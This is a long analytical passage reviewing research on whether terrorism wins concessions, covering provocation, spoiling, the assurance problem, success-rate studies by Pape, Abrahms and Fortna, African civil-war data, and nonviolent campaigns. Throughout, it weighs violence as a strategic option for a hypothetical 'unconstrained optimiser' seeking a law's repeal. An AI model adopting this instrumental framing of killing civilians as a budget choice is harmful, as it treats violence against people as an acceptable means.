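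Provocation works only on a government of "middling" brutality. One prepared to commit genocide would destroy the group's constituency, and one that sticks to arrests and trials can't be provoked. According to a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, people learn most about a government from an indiscriminate response if they know that it could have chosen a more precise one. Otherwise they may blame the damage on incompetence.

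Even a successful provocation doesn't bring a concession directly. *Do the Means Match the Ends* distinguishes attrition, which aims to improve a group's bargaining position, from provocation, which aims to improve its military position. The recruits and sympathisers that provocation brings are valuable to a group that can eventually take what it wants by force, but much less useful to one that needs a legislature to vote for repeal.

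Spoiling is meant to stop an agreement between the government and more moderate people on the attackers' side. It works only if the attack convinces the government that the moderates won't keep the peace. Kydd and Walter argue that it works best when the moderates look strong, because the government may then conclude that they could have prevented the attack and chose not to. If they look weak, the attack shows only that they couldn't prevent it, which the government already knew. Hamas's attacks were especially damaging to the peace process after Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election in 1996, when Israelis could see that he was popular and powerful.

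Groups engaged in outbidding compete with rivals for the same supporters. An attack shows that the group is more committed than a rival that might sell out. Outbidding requires at least two groups and a population unsure which of them represents it better. Kydd and Walter's main example is the competition between Hamas and Fatah. They point out that the enemy is almost incidental to outbidding, and that it could explain why some campaigns continue despite achieving nothing against the government. An unconstrained optimiser would compete in this way only if the supporters would later help it reach its goal and killing people attracted them better than the alternatives.

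So a group can gain something from terrorism without any concession from the government. But the organisation that wants a law repealed needs a concession, so its case is mainly one of attrition.

### A threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken assurance that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The difficulty of making such an assurance believable is the assurance problem.

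The problem can be written as a condition. Let H be the harm the government expects if the attacks continue, V the cost to it of the concession, and R the cost of encouraging other groups to try the same thing. Let q be the chance, as the government sees it, that the harm will continue even after it concedes. If it refuses, it expects to lose H. If it concedes, it expects to lose V + R, plus q × H from attacks that happen anyway. Conceding is better only if

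(1 − q)·H > V + R.

The left side is the harm that a concession would prevent, which is the pressure on the government. If H is 10 and q is 0.2, the pressure is (1 − 0.2) × 10 = 8. If V is 5 and R is 2, the government should give way, because 8 is more than 5 + 2 = 7.

Now the attackers double the threatened harm to 20, but this convinces the government that they will probably never stop, and q rises to 0.7. The pressure falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the government should refuse, and the attackers lose a concession they could have had. Doubling the harm would have increased the pressure only if q had stayed below 0.6.

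Some governments would never concede, however much harm the attackers threatened. If q keeps rising with H in a straight line through the two points in the example, the pressure peaks at about 8.5 and then falls, so it would never be enough to make a government concede if its V + R is 9.

The condition also overstates the pressure on the government by assuming that the attacks are certain to continue if it refuses. The police might catch the attackers first. If p is the chance that the attacks continue after a refusal, the pressure is (p − q)·H. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the original threat of 10 produces a pressure of only 4. The pressure depends on how much compliance reduces the chance of further attacks, so a government that expects to dismantle the group soon has little reason to comply.

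States have the same problem. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) uses it to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. In 2002 and 2003, Saddam Hussein had little doubt that the Americans could invade Iraq. But as the political scientist Robert Jervis noted at the time, the United States would not promise to leave him in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. In the terms of the condition, H was enormous and q was close to 1.

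A militant group's promises are usually less credible than a state's. No court will enforce a deal with the group, and it normally keeps the ability to attack again. Its members may also split, with one faction accepting the deal and another continuing to attack.

### What a concession teaches other groups

Even if the attackers were completely trustworthy (q = 0), the government would still have to consider R. Suppose giving in would make each of five other groups 10 percentage points more likely to start a campaign, and each campaign would do 10 units of harm. Then R is 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, the same as the loss from the concession itself in the example above.

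Kydd and Walter think that groups do study how governments have treated other groups. They write that Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000 convinced Hamas that Israeli resolve was weakening, and encouraged it to launch the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began that September. The uprising had other causes, including the failure of peace talks in July. But a Hamas leader expressed this kind of reasoning in 2005, when he said that violence had driven Israel out of Gaza and that Palestinians should apply the lesson to the West Bank.

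The Lebanese case also suggests that imitators don't always choose the same kind of target. Hezbollah had mainly attacked soldiers, while Hamas mainly attacked civilians. A government that makes a concession after attacks on soldiers may therefore encourage attacks on civilians.

A government therefore benefits from a reputation for refusing, and may refuse a demand it could easily meet. The research organisation RAND examined the arguments for never making concessions to hostage-takers, and compared that policy with a flexible one and with one that put the hostages' safe release first. Ransoms pay for more operations, and releasing prisoners undermines the criminal justice system. Yet the diplomats who had to handle the next hostage crisis still wanted some flexibility, which is understandable because refusing puts living hostages at risk to protect hypothetical future victims.

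A government can keep such a reputation without refusing every demand. Kydd and Walter suspect that governments often quietly concede inessential points, and suggest that a government can limit the damage to its reputation by fighting hard over issues that matter more to it.

Researchers disagree about how much reputation matters. Todd Sechser argues that weak states sometimes resist strong ones, and even fight losing wars, to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the target gains nothing by giving in, because it expects the challenger to make more demands anyway. Sechser's explanation depends mostly on R, and theirs on q.

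When an organisation wants only one law repealed, its demand is modest, so V may be small. But R is large, because being known for giving way would harm the government more than granting the one demand. Many other organisations also dislike some law, and if violence got one repealed, they would all learn that it can work.

### Why killing civilians raises q

The worked example depends on q rising with the violence. Abrahms explains why it should rise using correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones and others developed in the 1960s to explain how people work out what someone else wants. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. She may have been cold, but he inferred her aim from the effect of her action.

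Abrahms argues that people infer what terrorists want from the effects of their attacks. They see dead civilians, fear and economic damage, so they conclude that the attackers want to kill them and wreck their society. Even if the attackers have issued a statement asking only for a piece of territory, the attack makes a much stronger impression. A government has little reason to hand over territory to people who it thinks want to destroy the country.

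Abrahms's clearest case is Russia's changing view of the Chechens. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, most Russians thought the Chechens wanted independence, and about 70 percent opposed the war. The war ended with an agreement that gave Chechnya near independence. In September 1999, bombs in three Russian cities and districts killed 229 civilians, most of them in apartment buildings. The Kremlin blamed Chechens, although nobody has definitively established who was responsible. After the bombings, only 15 percent of Russians believed the Chechens were fighting for independence. Although 71 percent still liked the idea of trading land for peace, Russians no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a bargain. The reason they gave most often was the terrorist attacks.

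That last result is close to a direct measure of q. The deal was acceptable, but people rejected it because they thought the other side would break it. However, besides the bombings, Russians had also seen fighters from Chechnya invade the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan in August 1999, three years after Russia had conceded most of what the Chechens wanted. They therefore had good reason to think that concessions didn't bring peace, without making any psychological error. Attacks on civilians hadn't always ruled out a settlement, either. When Chechen fighters seized more than a thousand hostages in Budyonnovsk in 1995, the Russian government negotiated with them.

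An experiment can remove these complications, and Abrahms ran one for a later paper, *The Credibility Paradox*. Schneier (2013) reproduces its abstract in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*. The paradox is that acts that make a group's threat more believable can make its promise less believable. The subjects were a national sample of American adults. According to Young, in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*, they all read about a group that had captured American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons in return for the release of some of its members from prison. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them.

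The demand and the promise were the same in both versions. But subjects who read that the group had killed the hostages were 20 percent more likely to give its aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 percent more likely to think the group wouldn't disarm if its demand was met.

This is good evidence that killing raises q, but it doesn't show that killing reduces the pressure to concede, because H, the threatened harm, rises too. If a government starts with q at 0.5, an increase of 23 percent brings it to about 0.62, and the threatened harm would have to rise by about 30 percent to keep the pressure the same. A group that has started killing its hostages may well have increased the threatened harm by more than that. The loss of trust in the worked example, where q rises from 0.2 to 0.7, is much larger than the loss found in the experiment.

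The experiment measured only what people believed about the group. A reader who commented on Young's article suggested other reasons why violence might make a concession less likely. Voters may punish a leader who gives in just after an attack, which raises V. A concession after a successful attack may encourage more imitators, which raises R. People may also simply hate rewarding killers. If escalation raises V and R as well as q, a modest loss of trust could be enough to make the government refuse.

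Young also objects that the results come from a single American sample and may reflect how Americans thought about terrorism after September 11, 2001. Young adds that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme aims. Of the 42 groups on the State Department's list that Kydd and Walter examined, 31 wanted to replace a government. A government can hardly grant that demand and survive, so V is close to everything it has.

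If extreme groups are more likely to kill civilians, then inferring extreme aims from dead civilians isn't a bias at all. Imagine a government that thinks 30 percent of the groups it might face want to destroy it and 70 percent want something limited. It also thinks that 80 percent of the destructive groups would massacre civilians, compared with 20 percent of the limited ones. After a massacre, the chance that it faces a destructive group is

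(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38,

or about 63 percent. Its estimate has more than doubled, and it has only applied Bayes' rule to the evidence.

What an attacker could do about this effect depends on whether it comes from a bias or a sensible inference. If people misunderstand a group's aims, the group might hope to correct them by explaining itself better. Explanation would help less if they are generalising correctly from groups that behave the same way, because a group with destructive aims would offer the same explanation. *The Credibility Paradox* treats the effect as a mental shortcut, while Cebul and colleagues think the assurance problem would arise even between perfectly rational opponents. The experiment is compatible with both views, since its subjects may have been drawing on what they knew about real groups.

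### When a government might believe the promise

This doesn't make q high for every group, because the terms of the demand also matter. In Abrahms's sample, the few successes all came from groups that wanted territory rather than a different kind of society. A government can more easily believe that attackers will stop if they have asked for something specific and would have no obvious reason to continue once they had it.

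The people promising to end the violence also have to control the people doing the killing. Israelis argued for years about whether Arafat was unable to stop attacks by other Palestinian groups or unwilling to. Either way, a government considering a concession couldn't rely on his promise. Outbidding makes this worse, because a group that loses supporters to a more violent rival can't end the violence by laying down its own weapons.

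A record of keeping past agreements may help most. Cebul and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 1,028 American respondents, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In it, China demanded sovereignty over a group of islands administered by Japan and threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other disputed islands, while others read that it had later demanded more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

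When China had kept its earlier agreement, respondents trusted its assurances more and were about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand. They found its threats no less believable. As the theory predicts, greater military power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible. The effect on threats was about twice as large, so on balance power helped China coerce.

That result counts against any claim that becoming more dangerous always backfires. But respondents started out unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so the threat could become much more believable. A group that has already killed civilians has less credibility to gain, because few people doubt that it would do so again. More violence can still raise H, but it can't raise p much, while q may still rise a lot. The experiment also concerned a state that had killed nobody, so it provides little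 evidence about whether a terrorist group could earn the same trust.

An organisation could build a record like China's only by making agreements and keeping them, often over years. That record would also make it a better partner for legislators and allies, which would raise λ, the value of spending the budget lawfully. Attacks on civilians would put the record at risk, so the groups whose promises are most believable tend to have the most to lose by using violence.

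An unconstrained optimiser would find it especially hard to convince a government that its attacks would stop. It has no moral objection to breaking its word, so a government that understood this would trust its promise only as far as keeping it served the optimiser's goal. If it wanted only the repeal of the law, it would have no reason to attack again afterwards, and q should be low. But the government can't verify its goal, and an agent with larger ambitions would also start by demanding repeal.

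Spoiling avoids this problem because the spoiler doesn't need anyone to believe its promises. It wants the government to stop believing the moderates, who offer peace in return for a concession. Each attack raises the government's estimate of the chance that violence will continue after the deal. The same loss of trust that defeats an attrition campaign makes a spoiling campaign succeed. An agent that only wants to keep things as they are might therefore find terrorism more useful than one that wants a change. But blocking an agreement doesn't give a group the territory or government it wants, or get a law repealed.

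In *Does Terrorism Really Work?* (2011), Abrahms summarizes the research as showing that governments are more likely to refuse concessions when a group turns to terrorism or escalates it. The assurance problem is one reason to expect this. But selection effects could produce the same pattern even if governments believed every group's promises, so the explanation needs to be tested by comparing groups that differ only in their use of terrorism.

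## What happened to groups that used terrorism

Published success rates for terrorism range from zero to more than half, mostly because researchers have studied different groups and counted different things. But even a perfect count would not show how the groups would have done without terrorism.

### Counting successes

Robert Pape produced the best-known high estimate of how often terrorism succeeds. He looked for every suicide attack reported worldwide from 1980 to 2001 and found 188, nearly all of which belonged to 16 organised campaigns. Eleven of the campaigns had finished, and in six of those the target state moved its policy towards the attackers' main political goals. Pape thought a success rate of about half was remarkable, because military and economic pressure between states usually works less than a third of the time.

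The six successes vary a lot in size. The United States and France left Lebanon completely. Israel withdrew from part of Lebanon, part of Gaza and part of the West Bank. Sri Lanka opened talks with the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, and Israel released the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison. Pape accepted that most of these gains were modest and that governments could reverse most of them.

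Abrahms used a different method to reach the low figure of three objectives achieved out of forty-two, comparing each group's stated aims, such as a communist Peru or an independent Basque state, with what had happened by the time of the study. Abrahms rated each result as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success. Total and partial successes counted as successes, while limited ones counted as neither success nor failure. Counting limited successes as successes raises the rate from 7 to 17 percent.

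Some of these rules made terrorism look more effective. Abrahms credited every success to the violence, even if something else, such as a peace process, had contributed to it. He also did not penalise groups for provoking a government into a response that hurt their cause. But his standard for success was strict, since a group that wanted a state got no credit for winning a prisoner's release.

Four groups account for all eleven of Pape's finished campaigns, and Abrahms rated the same four.

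| Group | Pape, by campaign | Abrahms, by stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | 2 successes in 3 campaigns | 2 total successes, 1 failure |
| Tamil Tigers | 1 success in 2 campaigns | 1 partial success |
| Hamas | 3 successes in 4 campaigns | 1 limited success, 1 failure |
| Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) | 0 successes in 2 campaigns | 2 failures |

By Abrahms's ratings, these four groups achieved three of their eight aims, or 38 percent, compared with Pape's 55 percent. So the stricter definition of success explains only part of the gap between Pape's 55 percent and Abrahms's overall 7 percent. Most of the gap comes from the other 24 groups in Abrahms's sample, which achieved none of their 34 aims. Pape's method left out any group that had never used suicide attacks.

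The two counts differ most on Hamas, which accounts for half of Pape's successes and none of Abrahms's. Israel had agreed in the 1993 Oslo Accords to leave Gaza and the town of Jericho by 13 April 1994, but negotiations over the details had stalled. Hamas carried out suicide attacks on 6 and 13 April, and five days after the second, the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw. Pape concluded that the attacks had sped up the withdrawal, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin did say at the time that Israel should respond by speeding up the negotiations. However, Hamas had said the attacks were revenge for a massacre of Palestinians in Hebron, and Israel had already promised the withdrawal to a rival Palestinian organisation.

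Yassin's release is a weaker example. Israel freed him to get back agents who had been caught trying to assassinate another Hamas leader in Jordan. Pape knew this and did not think the release had taught Hamas that suicide attacks worked. If the release is not counted as a success, the rate falls to five in eleven, or 45 percent.

By Abrahms's count, Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers attacked mainly military targets. Pape's evidence that attacks on civilians succeed therefore depends entirely on how one interprets Israeli policy towards Hamas between 1994 and 1997.

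Ratings like these can also go out of date. Abrahms rated the Tamil Tigers a partial success in 2006 because they controlled much of the north and east coast of Sri Lanka, but the army destroyed the group in 2009.

### Larger counts

Studies of several hundred groups have found few outright victories. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, traced 648 groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended in some other way. Of the 268, 43 percent joined the political process, 40 percent were defeated by police and intelligence agencies, 7 percent were defeated by military force and 10 percent won.

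Ten percent of 268 is about 27 groups, or about 4 percent of the original 648. That is close to the result in Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), which found that fewer than 5 percent of 457 groups fully achieved their aims. The 10 percent figure leaves out groups that had splintered or were still active, while the 4 percent figure counts them as not having won. Leaving out the active groups assumes that they will eventually win as often as the others did, and counting them as failures assumes that they never will.

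The 43 percent of groups that joined politics are hard to interpret. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were more likely to join politics, perhaps because a government can concede something to them without giving up everything. El Salvador's FMLN, one of their case studies, fought for a revolution, settled for a peace agreement, and much later won the presidency in an election. Its leaders could reasonably call that a victory, though they might wonder how much of it they owed to the fighting. The FMLN was also a guerrilla army, so its record is weak evidence of what attacks on civilians contributed.

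The study also found that the largest groups lasted longer than the smallest and achieved their goals more often. Religious groups took longer to eliminate than other groups and rarely achieved their goals. These findings suggest that a group's size and aims considerably affect its chances of success, whatever tactics it uses.

Each list leaves out some of the winners. The RAND researchers recorded a group as having ended only when it no longer existed or had stopped using terrorism, so their victories exclude any group that won something large and kept fighting, as Hezbollah did. All 28 groups on Abrahms's list had stayed active since 2001, so the list could not include groups that had won everything they wanted and then disbanded, or groups that the police had broken up in their first year. It is hard to say which of these two omissions matters more.

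The RAND data may have another gap. The incident database behind the study recorded only international attacks until 1998, so the study could easily have left out a group that attacked only targets in its own country and disappeared before then.

### What a success rate leaves out

Even if all these problems were solved and everyone agreed that terrorist groups achieve their aims 5 percent of the time, the organisation that wants a law repealed still couldn't tell whether terrorism had helped those groups. They might have succeeded 10 percent of the time without it, or only 1 percent.

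*Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) shows how serious this kind of gap in the data can be. It challenges Pape's claim that foreign occupation makes suicide terrorism more likely. Pape collected data only on suicide attacks, which made up 188 of the 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period. About 95 percent of those suicide attacks aimed to end what the attackers saw as an occupation, but without data on the other attacks for comparison, this is weaker evidence for his claim than it sounds.

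Pape's data don't show whether occupation makes terrorists more or less likely to choose suicide attacks, because they don't show how many non-suicide attacks were also aimed at ending an occupation. If all of them were, then suicide attacks made up about 4 percent of the attacks against occupation and 100 percent of the rest, and occupation would seem to make terrorists less likely to choose suicide attacks. If none were, the pattern would be the reverse.

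Ashworth and colleagues pointed out that even data on every terrorist attack wouldn't explain why groups choose terrorism, because that also requires information about groups with similar grievances that did not use it. Judging whether terrorism works likewise requires comparing the success rate of groups that used it with the rate among similar groups that did something else.

Abrahms's sample allows a partial comparison of groups by their targets. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28 aims, while groups that mainly attacked soldiers and diplomats achieved three of their 14. Abrahms concluded that the choice of target decided the outcome, because groups that mainly attacked civilians failed even when their aims were limited.

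But the two kinds of group had different aims. Of the 28 aims held by groups that mainly attacked civilians, 18 were what Abrahms calls maximalist, meaning the group wanted to transform a country's political system or destroy the country, and three were territorial. Of the 14 aims held by groups that mainly attacked military targets, seven were maximalist and five were territorial. No group of either kind achieved a maximalist aim, as one would expect, since no government will agree to its own destruction.

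This leaves the eight territorial aims as the fairest comparison. Groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three of their five aims, and groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their three. If the choice of target made no difference, all three successes would still fall among those five aims 18 percent of the time (in 10 of the 56 ways to choose three aims from eight). Hezbollah alone accounts for two of the three successes. The result fits Abrahms's explanation, but eight cases are only weak evidence for it.

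A group's choice of target may also depend on its strength. A group too weak to fight an army may attack civilians instead because they are less well defended. If so, weakness explains part of the apparent effect of attacking civilians.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 weak groups and 100 strong ones, and that without terrorism, 5 percent of the weak groups and 25 percent of the strong ones would succeed. Terrorism raises any group's chance of success by 3 percentage points, and 80 of the weak groups use it but only 20 of the strong ones do.

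The 80 weak users succeed 8 percent of the time and the 20 strong users 28 percent of the time, for a total of 12 successes in 100. The non-users, most of them strong, have 21 successes in 100. Terrorism appears to lower the success rate by 9 points when it actually raises it by 3:

observed gap = effect of terrorism + gap that would have existed anyway

−9 = 3 + (−12)

The last term, the selection effect, could also have the opposite sign. If only large and well-organised groups could sustain a terrorist campaign, their record would make terrorism look more effective than it is. So the success rates alone, whether low or high, do not show whether terrorism helps or hurts a group's chances.

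### Rebels with and without terrorism

Fortna (2013) argues that most earlier studies lacked an appropriate comparison. *Do Terrorists Win?* compares the outcomes of civil wars in which rebels used terrorism with those in which they did not. The final version, published in 2015, covers 104 rebel groups, fewer than a quarter of which used terrorism under Fortna's narrow definition.

A big advantage of this design over a list of terrorist organisations is that every group in it was fighting a government in a civil war, so the comparison doesn't mix rebel armies with tiny cells. Fortna also looked at which groups used terrorism, then controlled for factors that might affect both that choice and the outcome of the war, including the rebels' strength relative to the government and whether the government was a democracy. In the invented example, controlling for strength means comparing weak groups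 with weak groups and strong groups with strong groups, which would reveal the 3-point benefit.

Fortna found that using terrorism did not benefit rebels. With the other factors in the model held constant, the estimated chance of a negotiated agreement was 0.98 percent for rebels who used terrorism and 6.58 percent for those who didn't. The estimated chance of outright victory was zero for rebels who used terrorism and 3.37 percent for those who didn't.

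All four percentages are low, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages themselves. In the model, an agreement was nearly seven times as likely without terrorism. The result for victory is less certain because rebels seldom win civil wars outright, so a few different outcomes could change the estimate considerably. The zero means that no group that used terrorism won in the data, but it doesn't mean that such a group never could.

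Wars in which rebels used terrorism also lasted longer. Fortna estimated a hazard ratio of 0.41, so at any given time such a war was 41 percent as likely to end as a comparable war without terrorism. If the chance of ending stayed constant over time, wars with terrorism would last about 2.4 times as long on average.

Slower endings alone would reduce the number of agreements reached by any given date, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. Multiplying 6.58 percent by 0.41 gives about 2.7 percent, still well above 0.98 percent. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that terrorism is associated with fewer agreements as well as slower ones.

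Fortna found that the groups that used terrorism did not win even against democracies, though it may be less ineffective there. Some people expect terrorism to work better against democracies because frightened voters can put pressure on the government.

These results are directly relevant to the condition for choosing violence. Rebels who avoided terrorism used their people and money mostly to fight soldiers. The difference in outcomes between the two sets of rebels therefore reflects both what terrorism achieved and what the groups gave up by using it.

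### Surviving without winning

A longer war can benefit a rebel group, since a group that is still fighting hasn't lost. Terrorism needs fewer people than holding territory, and small groups that hide among civilians are hard to eliminate. If terrorism helps a group survive, d, the chance of being put out of action, may be lower than the 50 percent in the worked example of the organisation that wants a law repealed.

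In a later study (2012), Abrahms makes a related distinction. As Thomas describes it in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, terrorism may help an organisation achieve "process goals", which keep the organisation going, without helping it win political concessions. A group can raise money, attract recruits and stay in the news for decades while the policy it objects to remains in place.

Longer survival with less chance of success may be a reasonable outcome for members who value the organisation itself. An unconstrained optimiser would value the extra years only for what it could do with them. If terrorism doubled its expected lifetime but cut its chance of an agreement to a seventh, it would have more time but be less likely to reach its goal. Extra time is more useful if circumstances are likely to improve, but an organisation that can survive without terrorism doesn't need it to wait for that.

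Long wars may also cause terrorism, which could explain some of the association between the two. A rebel group that has fought for fifteen years has had more time to try terrorism, and more reason to be desperate, than one whose war ended after two. If wars that neither side can win also tend to produce terrorism, they could explain part of the shortage of agreements too.

### More attacks, more talks

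Two studies of African civil wars seem to contradict Fortna. Thomas collected monthly data on whether each of 106 rebel groups that fought between 1989 and 2010 held formal talks with the government, and how many concessions it received. Thomas then tested whether talks and concessions tended to follow months with more terrorist attacks.

Each additional terrorist attack in one month was associated with about 16 percent higher odds of talks in the next, and with a 6 to 7 percent higher rate of concessions. These estimates control for the group's relative strength, the war's intensity and length, outside support and third-party mediation, among other factors.

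To avoid counting trivial concessions, Thomas limited the main measure to substantial concessions and ones that fully met a demand. A further test left out demands about security, food, medicine and supplies, and about procedural matters such as the venue of negotiations. An association remained in that test, but it was smaller, at about 4.5 percent per attack. Substantial concessions were rare, occurring in only 142 of the months Thomas recorded, so an increase of a few percent is small in absolute terms.

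Thomas explains the result with Schelling's idea of the "power to hurt". Attacks can reduce civilian support for a government through the intimidation and provocation that Kydd and Walter describe, and a government that is losing control has more reason to seek a settlement.

In *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2013), Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman studied the killing of civilians by insurgents. They examined more than a hundred insurgencies in Africa after the Cold War, according to their article for the political science site Good Authority. Up to a point, more killing of civilians went with a higher chance that the war would end in a negotiated settlement, but beyond that point the chance fell.

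Wood and Kathman suggest that disorder hurts a government more than it hurts the rebels, because the government has to keep order to win. Violence against civilians may also convince the government that the rebels will accept a long and brutal war. At very high levels of violence, however, the rebels may become so confident of victory that they reject the government's offers. Wood and Kathman found preliminary evidence that rebel victories became more likely at those levels, while Fortna found the opposite for terrorism.

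That evidence is hard to interpret because rebels who are winning take more towns and encounter more civilians, which gives them more opportunities to kill. A winning army could therefore kill civilians at a high rate even if the killing did not help it win. Wood and Kathman also treat a settlement as a sign that the rebels gained something, since rebels usually start as the weaker side. That is reasonable on average, but some settlements give rebels little more than safety from prosecution.

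### How the results fit together

The studies count different acts. Thomas used the Global Terrorism Database, whose broad definition includes attacks on government officials and government property. By this measure, 45 of the 106 African groups, or 42 percent, used terrorism. Fewer than a quarter of the rebel groups in Fortna's study did so under its narrower definition. Wood and Kathman counted civilians whom insurgents killed intentionally, whether or not the killings were meant to influence a wider audience.

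Thomas's explanation relies partly on selective attacks, which punish particular people for helping the government, and Thomas notes that indiscriminate terrorism can be counterproductive. Fortna's definition includes only indiscriminate attacks. So attacks on officials and collaborators may put pressure on governments while bombs in public places do not. If that fully explained the different results, the two studies would hardly disagree, and Fortna's would be the one about terrorism as most people picture it.

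The studies also measure success at different moments. Suppose a rebel group that attacks civilians wins six small concessions over ten years, but the talks collapse each time and the war continues. Another group avoids civilians and wins only two concessions, but the last is a peace agreement that gives it most of what it wants. The first group would look more successful in monthly data on concessions, and the second in data on how wars end.

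One of Thomas's own examples fits this pattern. In 2013, after attacks by the Islamist group Boko Haram and a brutal military response, Nigeria's government offered several times to negotiate. Thomas treats the offers as evidence that terrorism gives rebels bargaining power, and it may have done so here. But no peace settlement followed, and Boko Haram did not get the Islamic state it was fighting for.

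Talks are still worth something to rebels. About a third of the African groups had explicitly demanded them, and Thomas found that 64 percent of concessions came in months when negotiations took place. Talks also give a group recognition, which governments are often reluctant to grant. An agent that cares only about its goal, however, would value talks only for improving its chance of achieving that goal. Fortna's results suggest that they may improve it very little for groups using indiscriminate terrorism.

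A government may talk to attackers because it wants the violence to stop, but still refuse a final agreement because it doubts that they would keep it (the assurance problem). More attacks could therefore lead to more talks but fewer settlements. The three studies don't test this explanation, because they don't measure whether governments believed the rebels' promises.

### What the comparisons can show about cause

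Thomas looked at attacks in one month and talks in the next, to make sure the attacks came first. That rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but rebels and governments both look ahead. If a group expects talks next month, it may step up its attacks now to strengthen its position, or a faction may attack to prevent the talks. In both cases the attacks would come before the talks without causing them.

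A general offensive could produce the same pattern. A rebel group that is gaining ground may attack soldiers, officials and civilians at once, and the government may offer talks because it is losing the war. Thomas controlled for deaths in battle and for the group's strength relative to the government, but the measure of strength has only a few broad categories, from much weaker than the government to stronger, and is too coarse to show a group's gains in a single month.

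Thomas's method of recording concessions could also contribute. A concession counted only if it answered a demand the rebels had made that month. If groups tend to make more demands when they are more active, busy periods would offer more chances for a concession to count, even if the government was no more willing to make one.

Secret dealings add uncertainty to these results. Thomas recorded only public talks, and argues that this makes the finding conservative because governments are especially keen to hide talks with groups they call terrorists. This is plausible, and it would also mean that other studies miss some concessions and make terrorism look somewhat less effective than it is. Concealment could hardly explain Fortna's result for victory, since nobody can hide the fall of a government.

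Fortna's comparison has a different weakness, which is that it can control only for differences that a researcher can measure. Two groups may look equally strong on those measures while one has lost its best commanders, its foreign sponsor or the trust of the people around it. That group may be more likely both to turn to terrorism and to fail. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicts a similar pattern, in which rebels turn to irregular tactics after a defeat has driven away their recruits.

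A single unmeasured trait could explain the whole gap in negotiated agreements only if it both made an agreement nearly seven times as likely and was nearly seven times as common among the groups that avoided terrorism. That is a demanding requirement, but a smaller difference could still explain part of the gap, and several traits could work together. These figures are also uncertain because they rest on about two dozen groups that used terrorism.

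So Fortna's evidence makes it fairly unlikely that terrorism greatly improves a rebel group's chances of reaching its goal. If it did, the groups that used terrorism would need to have had an even larger disadvantage that the controls missed. The evidence is much weaker on whether terrorism seriously harms a group's cause or makes little difference to a cause already in trouble. That distinction matters less for an agent with a limited budget, because even an attack that achieves nothing uses up some resources and puts the rest at risk.

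Stronger evidence on whether terrorism affects a group's success would require comparing closely similar groups that differ in their use of terrorism for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Civil wars rarely allow this comparison, because leaders choose tactics based on how the war is going and researchers can't assign those tactics at random.

All 104 of Fortna's groups were also already at war. Those that avoided terrorism did better, but most of them still failed to win. Their record suggests that killing civilians is usually a poor way to fight a civil war, but it can't show how a group would have done if it had never taken up arms. An organisation trying to repeal a law has no army, so its best alternative to terrorism is more likely to be a strike, a court case or a voter drive.

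## What the same effort achieves by other means

The organisation that wants a law repealed needs to know how much its money and people could achieve without violence, which is λ in the budget condition. Nobody has measured λ for a real group, but two kinds of research bear on it. One counts how often whole unarmed campaigns reached their goals, and the other estimates how much one more protester or phone call adds.

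### Campaigns without weapons

The best-known count comparing unarmed resistance with armed revolt grew out of a workshop in 2006. Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, read the claim there that unarmed resistance could work better. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth thought of failures such as Tiananmen Square and suspected that the famous successes were outliers. Another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would test the claim properly.

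In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

Almost all of these campaigns aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede, so the count leaves out the American civil rights movement. Stephan and Chenoweth took the nonviolent campaigns from the literature on nonviolent conflict and asked experts to check for omissions. They took most of the violent ones from a dataset of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its demands within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won only significant concessions counted as limited successes, and those ongoing in 2006 counted as failures.

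Their first explanation is that more people will join a boycott or a march than an insurgency, because boycotts and marches are less dangerous and fewer people have moral objections to them. A large and varied movement can disrupt more of the economy, and it is more likely to include people officials and soldiers know. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Governments also find it harder to justify shooting unarmed people, so a crackdown is more likely to turn their own supporters against them.

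The explanation also covers the assurance problem. Members of a government can more easily bargain with or defect to people who have not tried to kill them.

The data support some of this. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were about six times as likely to succeed fully. Nonviolent campaigns were also far more likely to win when the security forces defected on a large scale. Such defections occurred in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones, but across all campaigns Stephan and Chenoweth could not distinguish the effect of nonviolent methods on defection from chance. Civil servants and business owners may have switched sides more often, but the data did not record that.

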